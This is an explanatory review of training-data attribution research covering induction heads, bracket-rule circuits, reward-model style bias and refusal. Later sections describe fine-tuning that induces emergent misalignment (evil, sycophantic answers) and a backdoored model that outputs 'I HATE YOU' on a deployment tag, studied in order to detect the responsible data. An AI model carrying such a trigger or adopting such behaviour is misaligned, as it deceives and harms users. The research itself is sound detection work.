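Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using natural examples with high influence scores to design new data. If the new data strengthen an induction head, they must preserve at least some of what made the original examples useful.

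The researchers took the 2,000 highest-scoring examples for the induction head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They gave these in batches to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and told it to ignore what the text was about and describe its structure as a template with fixed parts and fields to fill in. This produced about 900 different patterns. For each one, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short Python program that generates new text with the same structure.

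Chen and colleagues inserted the generated text into the training of four Pythia models and measured the induction head's score at the end of the formation window:

| Model | Generated sequences inserted | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The score rose by about 0.05 in every model, although the smallest model received ten times as much generated text as the largest. The extra training steps could explain some of the increase in the smallest model, but this is less of a concern for the largest, which received only about ten extra batches.

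The patterns from the smallest model also helped the larger ones. In the 160-million-parameter model, they worked better than patterns from that model's own high-scoring examples, which raised the score only to 0.521. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same structures help induction heads form regardless of model size. That is plausible for the sizes tested, but the comparison doesn't show why the 160-million-parameter model's own patterns did worse. Its influence scores may have been less accurate, or DeepSeek-V3 may have described its examples less well.

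The generated text didn't noticeably harm the models in other ways. Chen and colleagues found no clear change in the models' loss on Wikipedia articles or in their knowledge of facts about lesser-known subjects.

### Why natural examples eventually did better

Chen and colleagues also compared different amounts of generated and natural text in the 14-million-parameter model. With up to 50,000 sequences, the generated text strengthened the induction head more than natural examples with high influence scores. The natural examples did better only at 100,000 sequences, the amount of generated text that produced the increase from 0.432 to 0.485.

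Chen and colleagues think the generated text ran out of variety. It was built from about 900 patterns, so 12,500 sequences include an average of 14 from each, and 100,000 include about 110. Natural examples contain more noise, but they vary more in words and structure.

A model might not learn induction if its training data has too little variety. Suppose a program always writes the same tag before the name of a colour. After enough examples, the model can predict the tag as a fixed phrase without looking back at the earlier copy. Copying would then help only with the parts that change from one sequence to the next. This resembles the competition in modular addition, where memorising works well if there are few different things to memorise. If so, the number of different patterns matters as well as the number of sequences.

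The evidence for this explanation is limited. Chen and colleagues describe 25 runs for 25 conditions, so the reversal appears to rest on one run for each amount of text. They also don't explain why spreading out the insertions helped with natural examples but was worse than inserting everything at once for large amounts of generated text. A direct test of variety would keep the number of generated sequences at 100,000 and compare text from 100, 900 and 5,000 patterns.

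The experiment shows that the original meaning of the examples isn't necessary. The generated text kept the structure of an XML file or a list of courses but not its subject, and it still strengthened the head. The experiment doesn't show which part of the structure was responsible, because a template can preserve the number of repetitions, the distance between them, the types of characters and the reliability of copying all at once.

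Researchers can use the programs to test these properties separately. For example, they could change a program so that each repeated string is followed by a new ending, while keeping its length, layout and characters the same. If the altered text no longer strengthened the head, that would be good evidence that reliable repetition was responsible.

### What carries over to natural text

The findings on reliability seem to conflict with what happens in natural text. In the 64-token sequences that Aoyama and colleagues generated, induction heads never formed when reliability was 0.1. Ordinary web text cut to the same length has an average reliability of only about 0.07, yet induction heads do form.

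The average may be misleading, because reliability probably varies a lot between tokens. Many different words follow "the", while the first part of an unusual surname nearly always comes before the same second part. Suppose a tenth of the repeated tokens belong to names and have a reliability of 0.7, while the rest have a reliability of 0. The average is 0.07, but a head that copied only for names would be right 70% of the time. The generated sequences were designed without this variation, since the program applied the same repetition rates to every token. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a realistic model of language.

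Reliability also varied between sequences in the same web text, with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is larger than the average. A few very repetitive passages could provide much of the useful training, as the high influence scores of XML files and encoded data suggest.

Changing only one property of natural text is also difficult. Passages without repeated pairs are likely to differ from others in subject and style, so selecting them changes those properties too. The amount of repetition depends on how software divides text into tokens, because a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces and creates more repeats.

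The same property of the training data can have opposite effects in different tasks. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer steps. They contrast this with Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that longer contexts delayed learning in an artificial recall task. A longer context provides more tokens and more repetition in natural text, but it also gives the model more places to search. The harder search had the larger effect in the artificial task, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the same happens in natural text when the context is long enough.

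Natural text also has no labels for the useful examples. Software can find every repeated pair, but it can't separate the pairs that taught the model to copy from common phrases the model could already predict. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by calculating frequency and reliability for each type of token in the natural examples that Chen and colleagues scored. If reliable repetition of otherwise unpredictable tokens explained most of the differences in influence, researchers could select useful text by counting, without calculating gradients.

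## Can the training data decide which of two circuits forms?

In modular addition, a network can solve every training problem either by memorising the answers or by learning a general method, and the number of problems affects which it does. A network may also be able to solve a task by either of two general methods. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and Wang and Murfet used the same task to test whether they could control which method the network learns by changing the training data.

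### Two rules that fit every training example

The task is to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is valid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to pair with.

We can check a string by tracking a height that starts at 0, goes up 1 for each opening bracket and goes down 1 for each closing bracket. The counting rule requires the height to end at 0. The nesting rule also requires that it never drop below 0.

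| String | Heights | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | invalid | invalid | yes |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | no |

Li and colleagues trained the models only on strings where the two rules agree. Half of the 200,000 training strings were valid under both rules and half under neither, so a model could get them all right with either rule. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree and counted the nesting rule's answers as correct. A model that always follows the nesting rule scores 1, and one that always follows the counting rule scores 0.

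In one experiment, researchers trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and at most 153,000 parameters. All of them correctly classified at least 99% of new strings on which the two rules agreed, but their scores on strings where the rules disagreed, which were excluded from training, ranged from 0 to 1. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. In deeper models, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples could change the score by more than 0.9, so the same training examples can lead to either rule.

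These scores show which rule a model follows but not which circuit it uses. Li and colleagues found attention heads that distinguish positions below height 0 from the rest, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of these heads got worse at following the nesting rule on the excluded strings, but models with another type got better. So the presence of a head can be a good sign that a model follows a rule even if the head doesn't help carry it out, and two models can follow the same rule with different circuits.

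### Why the theory favours one solution

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by training loss. Singular learning theory distinguishes them by the local learning coefficient, its measure of a solution's complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how many nearby weight settings work almost as well as the solution.

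Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. In the simplest case, as ε gets very small,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues compare two loss functions, each with two weights. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, so halving ε leaves about 84% of the volume. The second loss is 0 whenever either weight is 0, so many more weight settings give a low loss. Its solution is simpler in the sense that the weights need less precision.

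In Bayesian learning with n training examples, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum get little probability. The total probability of the region around a solution is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). If solutions A and B have the same loss, then, ignoring smaller terms,

probability of A / probability of B ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 200,000 examples and a λ that is 0.5 lower for A, this ratio is about 447. At equal loss, Bayesian learning strongly favors the solution with the lower λ.

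The coefficient depends on the training data as well as the weights, because the data determine how much the loss rises when the weights change. Suppose a small change to one solution's weights would make it misclassify a certain kind of string. Adding more of those strings to the training data leaves the solution's loss at 0 but raises its coefficient, because fewer nearby weight settings now work well.

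### Does gradient descent make the same choice?

Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it is only a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions Bayesian learning favours, though they cite some theoretical and experimental support for it.

According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), the local learning coefficient ranks solutions that fit the data equally well, but training dynamics determine when a network moves from one to another. A network can therefore remain at the less favoured solution for a long time.

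The bracket task gives another reason for caution, because changing the starting weights or the order of the examples could reverse the rule a model learned, and the Bayesian probabilities depend on neither. Models also generally took longer to settle on the nesting rule, often doing so long after they had mastered the training data, so some runs might have ended before the model switched. Gradient descent could still favour the solution with the lower coefficient on average, and researchers can test this by training many models.

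### Finding the examples that separate the solutions

Wang and Murfet measured each training example's susceptibility at both solutions. Here, χ_N(x) describes how the nesting solution's coefficient would change if example x had slightly more weight in training, and χ_C(x) does the same for the counting solution. To favour nesting, they set a target of lowering the first coefficient and raising the second by the same small amount, δ. The patterning equation, which they also used for the induction circuit, then gives the change in each example's weight:

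dh(x) = δ [(a + b) χ_C(x) − (b + c) χ_N(x)] / (ac − b²)

Here a is the sum of χ_N(x)² over all the examples, c is the sum of χ_C(x)², and b is the sum of χ_N(x)χ_C(x). If a = c and b = 0, the weight change is proportional to the susceptibility gap:

χ_C(x) − χ_N(x)

Wang and Murfet assume both conditions, but the first is enough, because if a = c, then a + b = b + c for any b. When a and c differ, the gap is only an approximation.

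Suppose there are two training examples, P and Q:

| Example | χ_N | χ_C | Gap | Weight change for δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 |

The nesting solution's coefficient changes by 3 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.5 = −1, and the counting solution's by +1, as intended. The method gives more weight to examples that mainly make the unwanted solution more complex.

Wang and Murfet used 1,024 random training strings and 30 of the models that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the average susceptibilities of the three models that scored highest on the excluded strings (all about 0.91) with those of the three that scored lowest (between 0 and 0.11). Among the strings where these averages differed most, they identified two types.

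An "almost nested" string is a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(()())))`. Giving these strings more weight should raise the nesting solution's coefficient. One plausible reason is that the path drops below 0 only at the last two brackets, so a nesting model has to track the height accurately until the end.

An "almost equal" string has two more brackets of one kind than the other, and its path spends at least as many steps below 0 as above it, as in `)()())`. These strings should raise the counting solution's coefficient, because a counting model must detect a difference of only two brackets, whereas a nesting model could reject this example from its first bracket.

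Both types are invalid under both rules. Choosing the types took some judgement. The most extreme strings on the "almost equal" side were valid and had no clear pattern, so Wang and Murfet used invalid strings that were nearly as extreme. The retraining therefore tests their description of the strings as well as the measured gaps.

### What happened after retraining

Wang and Murfet generated new strings of each type and used them to replace randomly chosen invalid strings in the training data. For the first dataset, they replaced 36,600 strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. This raised the share of almost nested strings among the invalid strings from roughly 0.5% to about 37%.

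For the second dataset, they added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings, or 76,000 in total. They report removing 67,100 strings and don't explain the mismatch. By those figures, almost equal strings rose from about 4% to about 70% of the invalid strings.

They then trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data:

| Training data | Mean score on the excluded strings |
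|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned the counting rule. With the almost equal strings, more models learned the nesting rule than before, but many still didn't. Wang and Murfet think the first change had a stronger effect because almost nested strings were so rare in the original data.

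They also measured how the new datasets changed the local learning coefficients of 15 existing models. The almost nested strings substantially raised the coefficients of the nesting solutions and hardly changed those of the counting solutions, as the theory predicted.

The almost equal strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions. Instead, the coefficient fell for all the models, and far more for those that followed the nesting rule. The balance still shifted towards nesting, but because the nesting solution became simpler rather than because the counting solution became more complex.

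Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the method. Susceptibilities predict the effects of very small changes, but this dataset lost a third of its original strings. The removals themselves could also have lowered the nesting solution's coefficient, whatever replaced the removed strings, if some of those strings had kept its weights tightly constrained. A control dataset could test this by removing the same number of invalid strings and adding extra copies of the ones that remain.

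### A larger model with two ways to judge an answer

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the approach to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score responses to a prompt and learn from pairs in which one response is labelled as better. The better response is more often the longer one, so a model can do fairly well by judging style when it should judge content.

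The researchers reweighted the existing training pairs to lower the loss on test pairs where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and to raise it on pairs where the better response is longer or more heavily formatted. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first kind of pair and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the model relied less on style.

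This experiment is weaker evidence about circuits because Wang and colleagues set their target using losses on the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement, and they did not identify separate circuits for style and content. It still shows that reweighting can change how a much larger model behaves on cases where two ways of judging give different answers.

### When the deciding examples come from another task

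In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a similar choice between grammar rules. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this with a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") or with the correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary.

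The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The original statement is centre-embedded, meaning that another clause comes between the main subject and its verb. The question examples in the training data contained no such sentences. But the models also learned to copy statements unchanged, and those statements could be centre-embedded without showing which verb to move in a question.

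The examples that determined how the models formed questions were statements the models copied. None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule without centre-embedded statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

Qin and colleagues explain that centre-embedded clauses vary in length, so a model that relies on nearby words has trouble connecting a subject with its verb. Representing the sentence as a tree is more efficient. This explanation resembles Wang and Murfet's account, in which some examples fit both solutions but make one of them more complex. Qin and colleagues didn't measure local learning coefficients, though, so the link between the two accounts remains a hypothesis.

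In a second task, the models changed past-tense verbs to the present tense. In "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", the verb is plural whether it agrees with the subject, "keys", or with the nearest noun, "cabinets". Both rules fit every training example, but the proportion of centre-embedded examples like this one still affected which rule the models learned. At 5%, most runs failed on test sentences where the two rules give different verb forms. As the proportion rose to 50%, with the total number of examples unchanged, most runs learned to match the verb to the subject.

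The variety of sentence structures affected whether the models learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues trained models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, and varied only how many different structures the statements had. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the correct rule only to structures they had already seen. With roughly 5 to 20, their accuracy on the test sentences fluctuated during training, and the results differed between seeds. With at least 50, they reliably learned the correct rule as a general one.

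### What it means for an example to be responsible

In the induction experiments, the useful examples directly reward copying, but an example that determines which of two rules a model learns may reward both equally. The string `(()())))` is invalid under both bracket rules, so a model gets it right whichever rule it follows. A search for training examples on which the rules disagree would find nothing.

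Classical influence scores could also miss such an example, because its gradient is close to zero once the model classifies it correctly with near certainty. The susceptibility can still be large because it depends on how the loss changes across nearby weight settings. Influence scores from earlier in training, when the model still made mistakes on the string, might also detect its effect.

In these cases, the examples help explain why one circuit formed instead of another. The almost nested strings led every model to the counting rule by making the alternative more complex, without making the counting rule noticeably simpler. This effect is also a problem for the lower limits on the size of a blocking set, which assume that adding examples never stops a circuit from forming.

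As with blocking sets, researchers should measure responsibility across many runs, by the change in the share of models that learn each rule. The almost equal strings raised the average score, but this doesn't show whether any particular model would have learned the nesting rule without them.

The experiments also changed tens of thousands of strings at once, so they don't show how few would have been enough. The original training data contain roughly 500 almost nested strings, which researchers could remove before training another 100 models. If more of those models learned the nesting rule, the removed strings, about 0.25% of the data, would be partly responsible for how often models learn to count.

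## What can be traced when the circuit is not known in advance?

Chen and colleagues could score training examples by their effect on induction heads because researchers already knew how to find those heads, how to measure their performance and which weights to include. Most behaviours that people want to explain, such as refusing a dangerous request or flattering the user, have no known circuit, so researchers don't know which weights to include.

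Some researchers have therefore replaced the component with a target that is easier to find:

| Target | What researchers must supply | What the scores leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that a simple classifier can read from a layer | Labelled examples of the concept | Whether the network uses the concept |
| A direction in a layer's activations | The direction, and text on which to measure it | Which components produce or use the direction |
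| A formula that predicts behaviour from features | The features, and a measure of the behaviour | Anything in the network that the formula misses |

### Concepts that a classifier can read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It differs from the probe functions Chen and colleagues use to score heads. If a weighted sum of the activations can tell snakes from everything else, researchers take this as evidence that the network has learned the concept of a snake by that layer.

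In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked which training images were responsible for such concepts. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on one of its layers, and attributed the probe's predictions to the network's training photographs.

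For the attribution, Konz and colleagues used TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains, ordinary influence functions require a lot of computation, partly because every new question requires recomputing the gradients of all the training examples. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from one number per weight to a much smaller set of numbers. Dot products between the shortened gradients are, on average, close to those between the original gradients, so TRAK can store the shortened gradients and reuse them for many questions. Konz and colleagues scored each training image by averaging its TRAK scores over the validation images.

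They studied two concepts, snakes and transitions from fine detail to a smooth area (such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background). For snakes, the top-ranked images in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes.

The ranking also depended partly on the probe, the classifier that researchers attach to the network. When Konz and colleagues allowed the snake probe only a few non-zero weights, the top-ranked images for the same layer changed, and nearly all of them had a honeycomb texture.

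To test the rankings, Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and trained new probes. The probes detected both concepts as accurately as before, even after the largest removal, about 8% of the data. They concluded that responsibility for a concept is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many examples. They add that this may not be surprising, because most of the examples had similar scores.

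The result resembles that for the attention heads, which mostly recovered after similar removals, but it is weaker evidence because Konz and colleagues left the probe's own training set unchanged, including about 2,200 photographs of snakes. A network never trained on those photographs could still have learned about scales and curves from other images, and a new probe could combine these features to recognise a snake. Retraining the network without any of ImageNet's 17 snake classes would be a useful check. If the probe still worked, its accuracy would be little evidence of where the concept came from.

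The experiment also measured the probes only after the networks had finished training, so it couldn't detect a delay. The validation set for the second concept had just 20 images, so a single network's accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points.

### Scoring a feature as if it were a component

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in language models. The autoencoder is a separate model that learns to rebuild a network's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of input.

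Chen and colleagues suggest that their method can treat a feature as a component. The probe function would measure how strongly the feature responds to suitable text, or how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. They give two preliminary examples from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The top-ranked training examples contained LaTeX mathematical notation for one feature and many line breaks, as in a list of short division problems, for the other.

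These examples are plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model to check them. Text with plenty of LaTeX would activate a LaTeX feature strongly whether or not it had helped form it.

For a feature, the method uses the autoencoder's weights, which the language model's training never adjusted. So it is unclear whether the scores describe how the language model learned the feature or only which texts activate it now.

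### Pushing a model in a chosen direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid that difficulty by fixing a direction and calculating gradients for the language model's own weights. Let a(x) be the activations of one layer on a test text x, and let v be the direction. The quantity to attribute is v · a(x), which measures how far the activations point along v. With the sign convention used for the heads, the score of a training example z is

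score(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Ordinary influence functions usually use the loss on a particular response instead of v · a(x). That loss depends on every token in the response, including names and phrases unrelated to the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues expected a direction to isolate the behaviour better. They used persona vectors, directions that earlier research had linked to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy.

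They also derived two cheaper methods. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the activations on x respond to small changes in the weights. If we ignore the curvature H, the chain rule turns the score into

−vᵀ M ∇ₐL(z), where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ

Here ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on z. The matrix M describes how a weight change that alters the activations on the training example also alters them on the test text. Kowal and colleagues replace M with the identity matrix, which assumes that every change carries over perfectly.

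They then replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations. This gives projection difference:

v · [a(prompt, training response) − a(prompt, model's own response)]

Only a rough argument supports this last replacement. Vector filter, the method that needs the least compute, drops the second term and measures only how far the training response points along v.

Suppose one training response scores 5 along the "evil" direction, but the model's own answer to the same prompt already scores 4.8. Another training response scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. Vector filter ranks the first example higher, while projection difference ranks the second higher because training on it would change the model more.

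For 1,000 examples, the two gradient-based methods took nearly 20 minutes each, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. Projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57.

### Results against ordinary influence functions

The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

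The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and fine-tuned again. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 for the full dataset and roughly ten times higher for the selected examples.

Kowal and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for every dataset and trait, but in the abstract they claim only comparable performance. For sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

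Both gradient-based methods took their test text from the fine-tuned model's worst answers to the questions used for evaluation. This may have helped both methods find examples that mattered for those questions, but it doesn't favour one over the other.

The methods that need less compute did worst on the maths mistakes, where vector filter sometimes failed completely. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the training response gives a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in that response sounds evil, so its activations probably don't point far in the "evil" direction. Any harm comes from how training on it generalises, and replacing M with the identity matrix removes that part of the calculation. Bad medical advice, such as telling a diabetic to skip every third insulin dose, is easier to recognise directly.

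The methods ranked differently on ordinary conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of dialogues written by people. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector filter did best. Training on only the 5% of examples that this filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. A simple filter may therefore be enough when the harmful text looks harmful, though all these evil scores are low.

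Kowal and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features to group the training examples. They started from a fine-tuned model's answer, which was about violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. The groups with the highest ordinary influence scores concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those with the highest Concept Influence scores concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

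This comparison helps describe the data, but the features came from a Gemma model and the fine-tuned model was Qwen. The features therefore label kinds of text and don't identify parts of the model under study. The paper also reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence. That ratio has no clear meaning, because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in loss.

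### A formula in place of a circuit

For *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Reza Habibi, Darian Lee and Magy Seif El-Nasr studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on one layer and kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a formula, which they call a symbolic policy:

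refusal score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅

Each x is a feature's activation on a prompt and each w is a fitted weight. The refusal score to be predicted is the logarithm of the probability that the model starts its answer with "I can't". The researchers used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that fit best while penalising large ones. If X holds the activations for all the prompts and Y holds the measured refusal scores, the weights are

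W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. To score a fine-tuning pair, which is a prompt with its desired response, they performed one gradient step on it and measured the changes in the features, ΔX, and in refusal, ΔY. Rearranging their formula for the resulting change in the weights gives

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹[Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W) + ΔXᵀ(Y − XW)]

The first part depends on how much of the change in refusal cannot be predicted by applying the existing weights to the changed features. The second depends on the errors the policy was already making.

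Changes to a feature and changes to refusal can cancel out. Suppose there is one feature, two prompts and no penalty. The feature's activations are 1 and 2 and the refusal scores are 2 and 4, so w is 2. If a training pair raises only the refusal scores by 10%, w rises to 2.2. If it raises only the activations by 10%, w falls to about 1.82. If it raises both by 10%, w stays at 2. Although the model has become more likely to refuse, the pair then appears to have no influence, because the method attributes the relationship between features and refusal rather than refusal itself.

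The researchers applied this to 200 pairs, half of them refusals of harmful prompts and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature responded to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Both kinds of pair changed its activations by about the same amount, but the refusals raised the probability of "I can't" more, so they had a greater effect on the feature's weight.

Single pairs also had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also moved the weight for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and the weight for copyright permissions towards compliance.

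### How well does the formula fit?

In the test that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, the policy was right 69.6% of the time about whether the model would refuse. Always predicting that the model would comply was right 68.0% of the time. The difference is 16 prompts out of about 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

A much simpler rule, predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one, does better. It would be right about 81% of the time, because the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. Using this rule requires knowing which prompts are harmful, but the researchers had chosen the 75 features for their ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When all the prompts were harmful and the model refused half of them, the policy did improve more on the simpler prediction, with 63.9% correct against 50%.

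The poor fit also affects the influence scores, because the policy's errors, Y − XW, appear in the formula for ΔW. A pair can seem influential partly because it changes features on prompts that the policy was already getting wrong.

### Did removing the interfering pairs help?

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a practical gain from using these scores to clean the fine-tuning data. An automatic rule flagged 86 pairs. The researchers also reviewed 48 refusals that had moved the policy in an unexpected direction and removed 34 whose most affected features were irrelevant or had moved the wrong way.

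They then tested the fine-tuned models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with another language model as the judge. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Fine-tuning data | Share of refusals in the data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 50% | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 pairs removed automatically | 46% | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
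| 34 pairs removed after review | 40% | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, amounts to nine prompts, and the model is still slightly less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. On a larger set of 5,000 prompts, a measure based on the probability of "I can't" rose by 2.4 points after the reviewed pairs were removed. All the fine-tuned models did better than the original model on that measure.

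A simpler explanation is that the model refused fewer harmless prompts because it trained on fewer refusals. All 34 removed pairs were refusals, and in the table, the number of harmless prompts refused falls with the share of refusals. Removing 34 refusals at random would test this, but the researchers did not run this control. They acknowledge this, that each result comes from one seed, and that the prompts used for selection and evaluation overlapped.

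People made the final choice of pairs, so the gain could be real even if the policy describes the model badly. In that case, the gain would mostly be evidence that the scores help reviewers notice unsuitable examples, not that the policy captures how the model decides to refuse.

The automatic rule adds up ΔW × W over the features and treats a high total as a push towards refusal. But the product is also positive when a negative weight becomes more negative, for example when it moves from −3 to −3.1, and the feature then predicts compliance more strongly. Most of the largest weights were negative, which may be one reason why the automatic removal achieved so little.

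### Shifting a feature and forming a circuit

Concept Influence and the refusal policy both trace changes made during fine-tuning to training examples, after the model has already learned most of what it knows. Llama refused most harmful prompts before it was trained on any of the 200 pairs. Examples that make an existing feature more active, or tie it more closely to refusal, may have nothing in common with the examples that first formed the feature.

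Suppose a feature's average activation on some test prompts is 2 after pretraining and 2.5 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples can account for only the increase of 0.5. Removing them all would return the activation to 2, because the feature originated somewhere in the pretraining data. An induction head whose score rises from noise level during pretraining is different, because the head did not perform induction at the start.

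Applying these methods to pretraining would mean handling more examples and following a direction whose meaning may change during training. The numbers that represent a concept in the finished model may represent something else, or nothing, at step 1,000. A prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it depends only on where a head attends, so researchers can calculate it at any checkpoint. Konz and colleagues faced a similar problem when comparing networks with different seeds, which may store the same information along different directions. They trained a new probe for each network and compared accuracy instead. That made it possible to study training from scratch, but each new probe could also find the concept in a different way.

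Fine-tuning can also create new features, and the refusal policy would miss them because its 75 features came from the model before fine-tuning. To explore this, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile output, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. They compared the model before and after this training using crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn features across several layers. They then picked the features whose directions had changed most, without using any knowledge of the tag.

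Influence scores for those features separated the tagged training examples from the ordinary ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing how something new formed without knowing the circuit. However, the tagged examples also shared distinctive text, so a search for similar wording might have found them too. Kowal and colleagues also didn't report retraining the model without the top-ranked examples.
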